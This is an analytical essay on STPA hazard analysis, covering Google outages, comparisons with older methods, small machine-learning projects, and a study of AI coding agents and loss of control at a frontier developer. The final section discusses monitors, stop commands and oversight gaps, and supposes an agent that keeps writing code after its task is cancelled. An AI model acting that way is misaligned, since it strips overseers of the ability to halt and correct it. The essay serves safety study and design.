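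The scenario in which the rightsizer received a low usage figure stood out quickly. The software calculated this figure by combining data from several collectors in a complicated way. If the result was too low, the rightsizer would wrongly cut the quota to match, even if its adjustment algorithm worked as designed. Google's engineers had put a lot of effort into making that algorithm correct and reliable, but they understood the usage calculation less well.

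This neglect of feedback seems to be common. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus writes that, in his experience of training Google's engineers, most developers design the control path thoughtfully but spend little or no time on the feedback path. He partly blames the diagrams they use. A dataflow diagram shows which programs exchange data, but not whether the data is a command or a report that another program will use to make a decision. Who is responsible for each part of the system probably matters too, because the remedies for the rightsizer involved redesigning parts of Google's systems that had previously seemed unrelated to it.

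### A month's delay and no notice

In the 2021 incident, the rightsizer received incorrect figures for the resources used by a critical service in Google's infrastructure, and it calculated a new quota far below what the service was actually using. The designers had foreseen that a quota might sometimes be wrong, so the system delayed the reduction for several weeks to give someone time to intervene. But the system did not notify anyone that a reduction was pending, so nobody intervened. After the delay, the reduction took effect and the service went down.

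Holthaus describes what appears to be the same outage and adds that the delay was 30 days. Throughout that time, there were indicators that the unsafe action was coming, but no engineer was monitoring them, so the information never became feedback.

A reviewer who thinks of accidents as chains of events would probably fix the faulty usage calculation and consider the matter closed. Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that such a chain has only two states, normal operation and loss, with an abrupt change between them. STAMP adds a hazardous state, which can begin long before the loss. Google's system was in a hazardous state for weeks, and an engineer could have prevented the outage at any point in that time by cancelling the quota reduction. Engineers who watch for the hazardous state also have fewer things to look for, because many different faults can lead to the same one. Any error in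 the data collectors, the aggregation or the algorithm would have shown up as a pending quota smaller than the service's needs.

The delay inequality from the worked example explains why the waiting period only postponed the outage. The time to harm was 30 days, which would have been enough even for an organization that took two weeks to notice the problem, a week to decide and a day to act. But no one received notice, so the time to measure had no upper limit. A designer who adds a waiting period has to ask who will use it and how they will know that it has started.

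The notice is hard to design. The system cannot warn only about pending cuts that are too deep, because the same faulty figure that led to the cut would make it look harmless. It would have to tell the people who run the service about every large reduction, and they would need another way to know how much the service uses. At Google's scale, this could mean many messages about safe cuts, and engineers may stop reading them.

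Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say whether Google analyzed the rightsizer before or after the outage. If it was after, the analysts already knew that a bad usage figure could bring a service down. The case would then show that STPA describes the accident well, which is easier than predicting it.

### The results that Google reports

Google's early pilot of STPA, which Falzone and Thomas described in 2021, was retrospective. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recounts that two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and identified a number of defects. Doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google's better evidence comes from flaws that analysts found before those flaws caused an outage. By December 2024, Falzone and Treynor Sloss had reported hundreds of scenarios from some of Google's most complex systems,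 and each analysis took some engineer-weeks. The teams dealt with some scenarios through quick fixes and others through planned engineering work.

The most detailed example is a system for showing road closures on Google Maps, which engineers analyzed when they had only a design document. An outside supplier sends a file listing all current closures. The system compares each new file with the previous one and sends only the differences to Maps. Suppose 25th Street is in the second file but not the first, and the request to add it to Maps fails. If the third file also lists 25th Street, the system finds no difference and never tries again. Maps then sends drivers down a closed street, where there could be a parade.

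The program had a wrong process model because it was designed to treat the last file as the current state of Maps. Klein and colleagues summarize the example as "No component failed", which is slightly inaccurate because the scenario begins with a failed request. But requests fail routinely on a large network, and a good design allows for it.

In Google's 2025 podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says that reviewers had already approved this design when he asked the developers for an hour and a half of their time. They found about three flaws in that session and asked to continue. Five engineers eventually spent about 27 hours and found seven flaws, including time for the fixes, which only required rewriting the document. They had covered about a fifth of the control structure. Teams at Google rarely finish an STPA because they find so much early on, and they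 choose what to fix largely by how easy it is to fix. Snover, the other guest, contrasts this with the MIT approach, which comes from fields such as nuclear power where engineers have to deal with every scenario. A partial analysis can be well worth the time, but it doesn't show that the rest of the system is safe.

Thomas and colleagues credit the road-closure analysis with preventing a major outage for all users in a region. They also report that STPA has several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. These predictions are stronger evidence than the quota case, but the outages still happened, so finding a flaw did not ensure that it was fixed in time.

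The people who gave these accounts all teach or promote STPA, and none of them says what the same engineers would have found in 27 hours of ordinary design review. Google has also struggled to spread the method beyond its specialists. Holthaus writes that only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop attended, and that most participants did not go on to analyze their own systems.

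### Comparisons with older methods

At least one published comparison contradicts Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they do not respond, and compared the results with their earlier STPA of the same system. They counted 13 hazards that both methods found, nine that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found. Their item-by-item list has eleven that only STPA found, because two STPA hazards each match two in FMEA, but it still has eight that only FMEA found.

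The two methods found similar kinds of hazard, and neither found any involving human error, perhaps because the system gives the driver little to do. The causes identified with STPA were more detailed and more often included communication problems, such as a signal that arrives late. FMEA had the advantage of ranking its results by multiplying scores for severity, probability and ease of detection, while STPA has no step for setting priorities. The same researchers carried out both analyses, so what they learned about the system in the first may have influenced the second.

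Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, avoided that problem. They randomly divided 21 University of Stuttgart students into three groups of seven, which analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used fault trees on one system, FMEA on another and STPA on the third, so that each method was used once on each system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each task, and did not know the hypotheses. Each group then agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

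| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA yielded the most requirements, and the differences were statistically significant. It was also the slowest. Its share of the requirements was about a third larger than FMEA's and took about a quarter longer to produce, so part of its lead may reflect the extra time. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

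These figures are limited evidence because the experiment produced only nine lists, three for each method. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement on two lists was counted twice. If so, the row shows which method gave the longest lists, but not how much each method found that the others missed. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types partly by using Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may favour STPA. Nobody checked the lists against real accidents involving such systems.

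The best-known comparison in aviation is from 2014, when Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to the aircraft braking system used as the worked example in ARP 4761, the industry's recommended practice for safety assessment. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. Safety specialists discussed the study that summer on a mailing list, under the heading *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014). Matthew Squair noted that it compared STPA with a worked example in a standard. Another contributor was wary of generalizing from it, though he agreed that the traditional methods were not good enough. The caution seems right, because an example in a standard is meant to teach a procedure, and analysts who start from a published answer are well placed to add to it.

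The nuclear industry had reason to compare methods because plants were replacing older controls with digital ones. Ray Torok of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) told advisers to the US nuclear regulator at a 2013 hearing that utility engineers found the traditional methods less effective for digital equipment than they would like (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013). FMEA starts from the parts, so engineers spend time on many failures that don't affect plant safety. Torok suggested that starting from the accidents to be avoided might cut a 1,000-page FMEA to about 100 pages, though he was plainly guessing at the numbers. He also observed that faulty software can be safe if something above it manages the faults, and that a wrong specification can cause trouble even when the software has no faults.

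EPRI's comparison covered FMEA, fault trees, STPA and several other methods. It included a blind study of a reactor's high-pressure coolant injection system, which *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes as a test of which methods could identify the accident. This is the right kind of test because it checks whether a method finds an accident, rather than whether it produces a longer list than another method. According to the NRC, EPRI's overall conclusion was that no single method was sufficient and engineers had to combine several. EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories later developed a procedure that joins STPA to fault trees. Another NRC document is more favourable to STPA, and says it can be more effective than FMEA or fault trees for hazards with systemic causes, including in research independent of its developers.

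Together, the studies make it likely that STPA adds something to other methods, especially on software, timing and interactions between parts, but they don't support using it alone. A company with a training cluster would still want to know what happens when a disk or a power supply fails, and FMEA is a good way to find out.

### Analysis without readable code

Google's engineers knew what the rightsizer would do with a usage figure that was too low, because somebody had written the rule and they could read it in the code. Holthaus says that STPA narrows the search for a flaw from millions of lines of code to a few hundred, and that its scenarios point to the lines responsible. An engineer could not check a neural network in the same way, because no group of a few hundred weights contains a rule to read.

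This matters less for the quota outage. Suppose Google had replaced the rightsizer's algorithm with a network trained to predict each service's needs. The usage figures would still have come from the same poorly understood calculation, and the system would still have sent no warning of the pending cut. An analyst could have found both faults without knowing anything about the network. The same is true of most controllers in an AI pipeline, which are people or ordinary programs. For example, a scheduler that stops evaluation jobs when they appear idle could fail in the same way as the rightsizer.

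The road-closure example is less favourable. The engineers found the flaw by tracing the file comparison described in the design document. If the program had been a trained network, they could still have noticed that it received no report of what was actually on Maps, which might have been enough to get the design changed. But they could not have worked out that it would fail on the third file and never recover.

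Engineers can also read the rightsizer's code and check that, given correct figures, it will not cut a quota below what the service needs. If the controller were a trained network, they could only test many cases and hope that the untested ones were similar. They therefore could not rule out scenarios in which the controller receives correct feedback and still acts unsafely.

Feedback about computing resources is also easier to check than feedback about a model's abilities. A service uses a definite amount of memory and processing power, and an engineer who doubts the reported figure can measure it another way. A release board that doubts an evaluation report can order another evaluation, but that one may well miss the same abilities as the first. STPA would show the board that it depends on the report and should find out how the report could be wrong, but it would not provide a more trustworthy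 measurement of the model.

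## Small AI projects analyzed from data collection to use

Google's engineers applied STPA to programs whose rules they could look up. Two other groups have applied it to projects that train a model, treating data work and training as controlled processes, like a quota or a set of brakes. These projects are far smaller than those of the leading developers. One is an office tool, and another is a hospital alert that no doctor relies on yet. But the analysts could talk to people who had chosen data or built models, so their maps include early stages that an analyst working from a published safety framework might miss.

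### A tool that reads weekly reports

The Aerospace Corporation is a non-profit that advises US government space programmes. Its line managers write weekly reports on the customers they work with. The corporation wanted software to find "enterprise risks" in those reports, meaning problems that affect several customers at once, such as a shortage of consumables at a launch base.

*Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analyzes a tool that combines two language models. The first classifies whether a paragraph is negative in tone. Developers adapted it from XLNet, an open-source model, by training it on past reports that people had labelled. The second compares reports across customers, and if a negative item for one customer is at least 65% similar to an item for another, the tool flags it for a person to review.

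Crombie and Byrne start from four losses: customers' needs go unmet, outsiders get hold of customer data, the corporation misses a real enterprise risk, or the tool takes money from more important technology. They then list eight hazards and propose a control for each.

| Hazard | Proposed control |
|---|---|
| Managers leave negative items out of their reports | Reporting guidance from the chief engineer's office |
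| The open-source model contains hidden malware | Security requirements for acquiring and using models |
| Faulty model logic misses a whole category of risks | Periodic review by the chief engineer's office |
| The tool produces too many false positives | A required false-positive rate for the end of tuning |
| The tool overlooks an important enterprise risk | Tuning criteria for the detection rate |
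| The tool produces too many false negatives | A tuning test with feedback from users |
| The tool costs too much over its lifetime | Simple models that are cheap to maintain |
| Confidential information from the reports gets out | Access controls and firewalls |

By the handbook's rules, the malware and the faulty logic are causes and belong in the fourth step. The first row is the most useful here because no model can flag a risk that nobody wrote down, and an analyst can see this without knowing anything about XLNet. In the control loop for this hazard, the chief engineer's office trains the managers to report bad news and receives the number and source of negative items as feedback. A count of zero is ambiguous, because a manager who reports no problems may have none or may be keeping quiet about them. The office would need a second source of information, such as the customers.

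### Tuning to a required false-positive rate

In the control loop for false positives, the model developer is the controller and model tuning is the controlled process. The developer's decision rule contains the false-positive rate the tool must reach, and the developer's process model contains the rate achieved so far. The developer sends tuning criteria to the training process, receives training results back, and keeps tuning until the achieved rate is no higher than the required one.

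A manager can choose the required false-positive rate, the share of harmless paragraphs that the tool may flag, without predicting how the network will behave. Suppose, with invented figures, that the managers write 2,000 harmless paragraphs a week and the reviewers have time to read 40 false alarms. The rate must then not exceed 40 in 2,000, or 2%. This calculation depends on the length of the reports and the reviewers' working hours, so a manager could do it before anyone had chosen a model. The developer finds out by trying whether tuning can get the rate down to 2%.

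The developer's process model can also be wrong. If the developer measures the rate on reports used to train the model, it will probably look better than it should. The reports also change as programmes begin and end, so last year's rate may no longer hold. For this reason, Crombie and Byrne recommend monitoring both the incoming data and the results.

A limit on false positives is not enough by itself, because a tool that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero. Crombie and Byrne therefore add a requirement on the true-positive rate, the share of real risks that the tool detects. However, against the hazard of too many false negatives they set a requirement on the true-negative rate, which looks like a slip. The rates are related as follows:

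false-negative rate = 1 − true-positive rate

true-negative rate = 1 − false-positive rate

A requirement on the true-negative rate thus limits false positives a second time, and a tool that flags nothing would score 100% on it. The mistake does little harm here because a separate requirement covers detection. But the row looks complete, and a reviewer who checked only that every hazard had a constraint would not have noticed the mistake.

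### What the counts mean

The analysis of the text tool produced 13 control structures. From these, Crombie and Byrne derived 69 loss scenarios that explain unsafe control actions, and 86 others in which a suitable command has no effect or the wrong effect. They proposed more than 100 mitigations.

The totals depend heavily on the procedure. Of the 69 scenarios, 39 come from asking the same three questions about each of the 13 structures, so any 13 structures would have yielded 39. The questions are whether the decision rule is inadequate, whether another controller gives an unsafe instruction, and whether the controller itself fails. Crombie and Byrne attribute a further 19 scenarios to flawed process models and 25 to inadequate feedback. These counts add up to 83 rather than 69, so some scenarios presumably appear under more than one heading. The counts in the other group do match its total,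 with 23 commands that nobody executes, 33 that somebody executes badly, and 30 problems in the controlled process.

Most of the mitigations concern how people run a project. They include reviewing the requirements at the start, writing a maintenance plan, arranging peer reviews of the development steps and appointing independent reviewers. Crombie and Byrne identify only two approaches as specific to AI, selecting suitable training data and monitoring what goes into the model. The STPA results are therefore partly a restatement of good project management. They are still favourable on timing, because a company can adopt nearly all of these measures before it trains anything. Crombie and Byrne do not report which measures the corporation adopted, or whether the tool missed fewer risks as a result.

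### An image processor with no reviewer

The second system was still a concept. It would detect faint targets in infrared images to help track objects in space. A U-Net, a type of neural network, would process each image independently of earlier ones, and the user would get the result almost immediately. Monitors would check the network's inputs and outputs.

Crombie and Byrne concentrated on technical faults in this system's architecture and paid less attention to how people would develop it, explaining that they treated the system as being in the concept phase. That reason is slightly odd, because analyzing development decisions would take the least effort in that phase, before anyone has settled who will choose the training images or decide when the network is good enough.

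The design of the system may explain the shift better. A person reviews every item that the text tool flags and can discard the bad ones. The image processor works too fast for human review, so it relies on monitors instead. But the monitors also need training or tuning, and predicting whether they will catch an unusual image presents an analyst with the same difficulty as the network itself. Crombie and Byrne found that the developers would need tools for studying the monitors' statistics and the image data, which amounts to a need for better feedback. They had not finished the analysis when they presented it in September 2023, so these are early conclusions.

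### Three projects and nine control diagrams

Rismani and colleagues chose three projects with very different models. A hospital in the Netherlands is developing an alert for late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection in premature babies. The alert uses linear regression, which multiplies each medical variable by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers in Canada are developing an insulin controller for people with diabetes. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The third project concerns text-to-image models, which film-makers and other artists use to draft storyboards.

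The cases differed in the type of model and in the amount of information available. For the sepsis alert, the lead author had a preliminary meeting with the developers and then relied mainly on their published paper. For the insulin controller, she met two reinforcement learning researchers every month for eight months. For the image case, she drew on interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such models or managed their release, and on a workshop with 15 artists.

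Each project has three system boundaries and a control diagram for each.

| Project | Part of the pipeline | Main controllers | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Collecting and processing data | Data teams, hospital database manager | 9 |
| Sepsis alert | Building and evaluating the model | Data scientist | 12 |
| Sepsis alert | Use in the hospital | Physician, alert | 12 |
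| Insulin controller | Designing the algorithm | Developer | No total given |
| Insulin controller | Delivering insulin | Algorithm, pump, glucose monitor | 17 |
| Insulin controller | Patient care | Physician, caregiver, device | No total given |
| Storyboarding | Processing data | Responsible-AI team, product team, filters | 22 |
| Storyboarding | Combining the model with filters | Responsible-AI team, product team, three models | 16 |
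| Storyboarding | A film-maker's use | Client, film-maker | 9 |

None of the nine boundaries encloses a model alone, mainly because developers do not control what a model learns. There is also a practical reason. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), the earlier study that the storyboarding case comes from, reports that an image model's architecture was hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure. Unlike a pump, whose valve has a known job, a neural network has no part that an analyst can clearly identify as controlling another.

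Rismani and colleagues turned this experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), for people who build AI products without a background in system safety. Analysts follow the four steps of STPA but look for losses that include physical harm, poor performance, and social harms such as discrimination or lost privacy. The running example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One unsafe control action is the judge entering incorrect information. A possible cause is that the software returns a score without any feedback on the quality of the judge's input. An analyst can notice that this feedback is missing without knowing how the software calculates the score.

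### Data that contain the doctor's suspicion

The sepsis alert is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect an infection. Early symptoms resemble those of other conditions, laboratory tests show the disease only when it is well advanced, and antibiotics given too readily have side effects. The developers train the model on hospital records. One of the five hazards at the data stage is that the training set contains features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis.

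Suppose the records show when somebody ordered a blood culture. Babies with such an order have sepsis more often than others, so a model trained on those records would learn to rely on the order. The alert would then go off when the doctor was already acting.

A test after training might well miss this fault. If the developers take their test cases from the same records, those cases will also contain the orders, and the model will score highly on the babies for whom the alert comes too late. A person reading the list of variables before training could find the fault in an afternoon. In this case, inspecting the data would probably reveal more than testing the finished model, contrary to what the objection assumes. The analyst does need to know that a model will use whatever helps it predict the answer, but that is among the safest predictions about machine learning.

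Linear regression also makes the case easier to analyze than most. Because the model is a list of weights, a doctor could see a large weight on blood cultures and object, which nobody could do with a text-to-image model.

The analyst still needs a clinician to say which variables reflect suspicion, but the control diagram for the data stage includes no clinicians. It also leaves out the people who enforce the hospital's privacy rules, although the first hazard on the list is a breach of those rules. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge both omissions. One of their loss scenarios is that the data team did not consult physicians, so they evidently knew about the problem, but they could not have found it from the diagram. The diagram also shows separate teams for collecting and processing the data, although the same people did both in this project.

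For the hospital stage, they drew two versions of the diagram. If physicians may ignore the alert, the physicians are at the top and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert is above them and the alarm is a control action. The model is the same in both versions, but a false alarm is much more dangerous in the second because physicians are not allowed to disregard it. The hospital decides whether to require action, and it can examine the consequences of that decision before a model exists. So far the alert runs only in "shadow mode", in which it makes predictions for research but clinicians do not use them.

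### A word filter and a missing report

The dataset stage of the storyboarding case begins with a choice of source data and ends with a training set of images and captions. Companies publish little about how they do this work, so *Beyond the ML Model* takes its steps from the data card (a published description of a dataset) for Google's image model Parti. Six filters remove sensitive records, text that is not in English, adult images, text associated with adult content, captions that do not match their images, and text that is mostly numbers.

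A responsible-AI analyst sets the safety requirements for the data and gives them to a product manager, who passes them on to the data scientists. The data scientists design the filters and choose the thresholds. The analysis identified 22 unsafe control actions at this stage, one of which can be traced from loss to constraint.

The loss is reduced diversity in the images that artists can make, and the hazard is a training set that does not represent a diverse range of people and cultures. The unsafe control action is that the data scientists apply a filter for non-English text that also removes English words that are new or used only by certain social groups. New words often come from marginalized groups, so the finished model may not recognize words that artists from those groups use.

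This could happen because of missing feedback. In the control diagram, the responsible-AI analyst sends requirements to the data scientists but gets no report on the resulting dataset. The analyst asked for English captions and believes that the filter removed all non-English captions and no others. The data scientists may know how many captions it removed, but a large number would not surprise them, since so much text on the internet is in other languages. Rismani and colleagues conclude that the missing feedback suggests a lack of quality control and perhaps a need for somebody to approve the dataset.

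A suitable constraint would be that nobody may train on the dataset until the responsible-AI analyst has read a sample of the captions each filter removed. An analyst who approved the dataset based only on the number of captions would still have the same wrong belief.

The team can do all of this before training, including the check, because the filter is ordinary software that they can run on real captions. They can also safely predict that the model will handle the missing words badly, but they can only learn how badly, and whether artists will mind, by testing the trained model.

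Another entry at this stage is that the responsible-AI team delivers its filtering requirements too late. The team may have too many reviews to do at once, or the product team may not have told it what the product is for. The product team then goes ahead with default or outdated filters. The delay leads to all three of the stage's hazards (poor-quality data, harmful content and a lack of diversity), even if no filter malfunctions.

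The same lead analyst also applied FMEA to the filters and found 22 failure modes, by coincidence the same number. Both methods identified the problem with new words. Only STPA identified the late requirements, because the FMEA went through the filtering steps, and a deadline between two teams is not a filtering step. FMEA again had the advantage of ranking the failure modes. A filter that catches only some of the sensitive data scored 315, while a missing filter scored 80, largely because the team would notice a missing filter more easily.

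### Three kinds of unsafe control action

Rismani and colleagues sort the unsafe control actions in the three projects into three kinds. The most common kind, *functional*, results from a malfunctioning controller, such as an insulin pump that cannot release enough insulin. The second is *poor design decisions or misuse*, such as choosing a bad filter threshold or using variables that reflect a doctor's suspicion. The third is *poor communication or coordination*, as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to meet them before a launch.

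The handbook would again count malfunctions and misunderstandings as causes, but the classification is useful because the kinds differ in how much an analyst has to know about the model. An analyst needs to know the least for poor communication and usually needs some general knowledge of training for a design decision, as in the blood culture case. Functional problems require the most knowledge when the controller is a trained model.

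In the insulin controller, a learned algorithm sets the amount and timing of each dose, the pump delivers it, and a monitor reports the patient's glucose level. The hazards are doses that are too large or too small. Of the seven loss scenarios, five concern equipment and signals, such as a glucose monitor that is broken or takes readings too often or too rarely. An engineer could investigate all five without examining how the algorithm works internally. The other two are a badly designed reward and "improper design and training" of the algorithm. The second of these covers the possibility that the algorithm may have learned the wrong doses, but it doesn't indicate which patients would receive them or when. Engineers have to run experiments on the trained controller to find that out.

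The diagram for the design stage gives part of the answer by showing that the developer controls the reward, the simulated patients and the information the algorithm receives. The reward might favour a quick fall in glucose over long-term health, or the simulation might leave out some groups of patients. The researchers want to personalize doses because clinical trials often exclude people with other illnesses and people from minorities. If the simulated patients resemble those in the trials, the algorithm may repeat the problem it was meant to solve. Anyone can check who is in the simulation before training starts.

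### Abilities that change faster than safeguards

A model's abilities can also change after the analysts have drawn the map. According to PHASE, a new ability in a generative model may amount to a new control action. If it does, the analyst has to redraw the map with an arrow for that action.

In the second stage of the storyboarding case, one filter checks the artist's prompt, the image model draws the picture, and a second filter checks the result. One of the 16 unsafe control actions is that the responsible-AI team fails to update the filters' thresholds for the new product. This could happen because the team lacks time, nobody is sure who owns the filters, or nobody knows how to change them. The product team, which adjusts the image model, does not see the output filter's results, so it would not notice.

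Suppose that the old model could not draw legible text and a retrained version can. A filter for adult images would work exactly as before and let through a forged prescription. Before training, an analyst can require the responsible-AI team to review the thresholds after every retraining and make sure the filter results reach the product team. The analyst can also check that the reviews will keep pace with the retrainings, which the evaluations in the worked example did not. But the team will not know to look for forged prescriptions until somebody thinks of them or comes across one.

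The problem is harder for the insulin controller, because reinforcement learning can let a device keep adapting to its patient. No team decides to retrain it, so no event triggers a review. The analyst would have to set a limit on how far the doses may change before someone reviews them again, much like the limit in H2 of the worked example.

### Limits that the analysts acknowledge

*Beyond the ML Model* describes its analyses as proofs of concept. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each stage, and no member of the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The people who build image models gave interviews but did not take part in the analysis, and the interviewer asked them not to share confidential information. The results depend on who draws the map because, as Rismani and colleagues warn, false assumptions in it make the whole analysis inaccurate.

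In the later paper, Rismani and colleagues point out that the language of control and feedback does not suit decisions that people reach together. In the sepsis project, for example, the data scientist and the physician collaborate on the model, so PHASE draws their exchange as a sideways arrow. The third step examines only control actions, so bad advice from the physician can appear in the analysis only as a reason for the data scientist's mistake. Rismani and colleagues also caution that a company could use a careless analysis to justify an unsafe design, and they note that none of the three cases involves an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps of its own.

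The analyses of the image case are also hard to validate, because they predict failures that may never have happened. The team checked the predictions against published research, and many matched known problems, such as filters that miss adult content. This supports the method only weakly, because the team knew the field and text-to-image models were already in wide use. The predictions that matched no published problem, such as the one about new words, would be better evidence if they proved correct. A company with a caption filter could test that one by reading what the filter throws away.

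## An AI coding agent inside a frontier developer

None of the three projects that Rismani and colleagues studied involved an AI agent, but leading developers now use agents to write their own software. An engineer gives the agent a task, the agent writes and runs code, and people and other programs check the result before it enters the company's codebase. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 workshop paper by Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś, analyzes this arrangement with three methods. An agent that can change the codebase may also be able to change the software that trains and tests later models, so a hazard in this arrangement can affect the rest of the pipeline.

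Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. The definition concerns what people can do, so it applies whether the AI is hostile, mistaken or just working fast. An ordinary software bug counts only if it contributes to that state.

The analysis uses a composite company based on safety frameworks, risk reports, laws, and what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about monitoring their own agents. The company has a reasonable set of protections: restricted access to model weights, automated monitoring with some human review, code review by people, sandboxes (closed-off environments in which an agent runs), and a process for reporting incidents. The analysis then examines what could still go wrong.

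Carlucci and colleagues list six losses, all to the company: stolen intellectual property, breaches of its ethical standards or safety policies, a damaged reputation, lost revenue, legal trouble, and lost human control over its infrastructure or codebase. They do not include injury to people outside the company. They admit that this "appears to understate the stakes", but argue that including society's losses would blur the system boundary. This argument is not entirely convincing, because a loss can fall outside the boundary while its causes lie inside. In the worked example, serious harm to people counted as a loss even though the customers were outside the system.

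### Why they set aside probabilities and fault trees

In quantitative risk modelling, an analyst splits a threat into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines the estimates. SaferAI, where Kryś works, has done this for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Such attacks have a standard catalogue of steps and decades of data behind them. Carlucci and colleagues found nothing comparable for loss of control. There is no agreed way to divide it into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to calculate a rate, and tests of what models tend to do are still too immature to provide the probabilities.

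If an analyst multiplies the probabilities of three steps, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A figure that uncertain is of very little use to a release board.

Carlucci and colleagues set aside Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) because it deals with parts one at a time. They also rejected fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams. All three focus on failed parts and assume that an identifiable event sets off the accident, but a company that loses control gradually may never have such an event. They also passed over the Hazard and Operability Study, which assumes a process with well-defined stages and a clear design intent.

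They rejected these methods by argument, without trying any of them on the coding agent. An agent's code does pass through definite stages on its way into the codebase, and an FMEA of those stages would be feasible. Earlier comparisons suggest it might find a few things that STPA misses.

### Reading safety frameworks as a design

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which C. H. Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis, is meant for systems that exist only as a concept. Its input is a concept of operations, a document describing who will control what, with which powers and feedback. AI developers do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their composite company and checked whether each control loop was complete, whether somebody was responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers were coordinated.

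They worked in two passes. In the first, they drew the control structure using only the companies' own documents and laws in force. Where these sources identified no controller or no feedback, they recorded an absence instead of guessing. In the second, they compared the resulting requirements with research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. They do not report how many requirements got each mark, so the published findings come almost entirely from the first pass.

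The control structure has 21 rows, each with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel. Five of its 15 controllers are AI models that monitor the agent or review its code, four are infrastructure, and six are people or teams. The first pass produced about 50 findings. The sources describe the day-to-day checks on the agent in some detail but contain much less about who sets the rules and who coordinates the controllers. Most of the findings about the day-to-day checks concern quantities, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code.

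Four control actions have no named executor:

- keeping the policy on what the agent may access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and summarizing the assessments for the state of California;
- pausing or restricting the model if confidence in it drops, or handing its work to a weaker trusted model or to people;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

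The second and fourth are legal duties under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). The law assigns them to the developer as a whole, which must decide who carries them out. The developer has 24 hours to tell an authority about an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury. If the security team assumes the lawyers will file the report while the lawyers wait for the security team to confirm the facts, the deadline can pass even though no one refused to act.

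Carlucci and colleagues stress that there may be an owner the company has not disclosed. Combining several companies' documents can also create gaps that no single company has. Feedback is absent in five of the 21 rows. Two of these belong to the executive safety officer, who decides on scaling up and can authorize temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. Such gaps would be a serious fault in any control structure. But under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, the company's own experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive it, along with internal criticism of it, before they decide. At least one of the two gaps therefore looks mostly closed at Anthropic.

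The sources describe four mechanisms that enforce limits on the agent: access controls, a list of permitted commands, automatic tests of security-related code, and sandboxes. They do not specify who writes the policy that each one enforces. Suppose someone adds one exception a week to the list of permitted commands, always for a good reason. After a year, a reviewer has approved 52 exceptions individually, but nobody was responsible for checking what the agent can do with all of them together.

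Finally, the composite company has a named person who can widen the use of a model, by allowing that temporary deployment before the audit, but nobody with the authority to narrow it. This finding is weaker than it looks, because elsewhere in the same control structure the safety officer can restrict the scope of deployment. The company probably lacks only a named person who can pause a model already in use when something goes wrong. Like the duty officer in the worked example, that person is needed most at short notice.

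An analyst could reach all these findings without having seen a model, and a company could fix most of the problems by adding a person's name to a document. Analysts use STPA to examine questions such as whether that person would then have enough information and time to act.

### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues simplified the company to three controllers, from top to bottom: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. The codebase, below the agent, is the controlled process. The engineer can stop the agent, instruct it through a chat window or change its permissions. The oversight team can also stop the agent, or replace its output with a trusted model's. The agent writes code and executes commands.

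Six of the 22 unsafe control actions in the analysis belong to the agent. One is writing code after the engineer has cancelled the task. An analyst can write that entry for any coding agent, and can design a cancellation that cuts off the agent's access whatever it does next. The entry does not indicate how often a particular agent would keep working after a cancellation.

Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazards and work through one in detail, in which the safeguards do not match the model's "actual capabilities" or its degree of autonomy. Hazard H1 in the worked example was almost the same, but it referred to *measured* abilities. The word "actual" extends the hazard to abilities that every test has missed, which could cause some of the worst harm, but it also means the company can never be certain that it is out of the hazardous state. The constraints raise the same difficulty. The safeguards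 must match or exceed the model's abilities at all times, and if they fall behind, the company must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen them or restrict the model. STPA shows that someone must detect the mismatch but does not provide a test for doing so.

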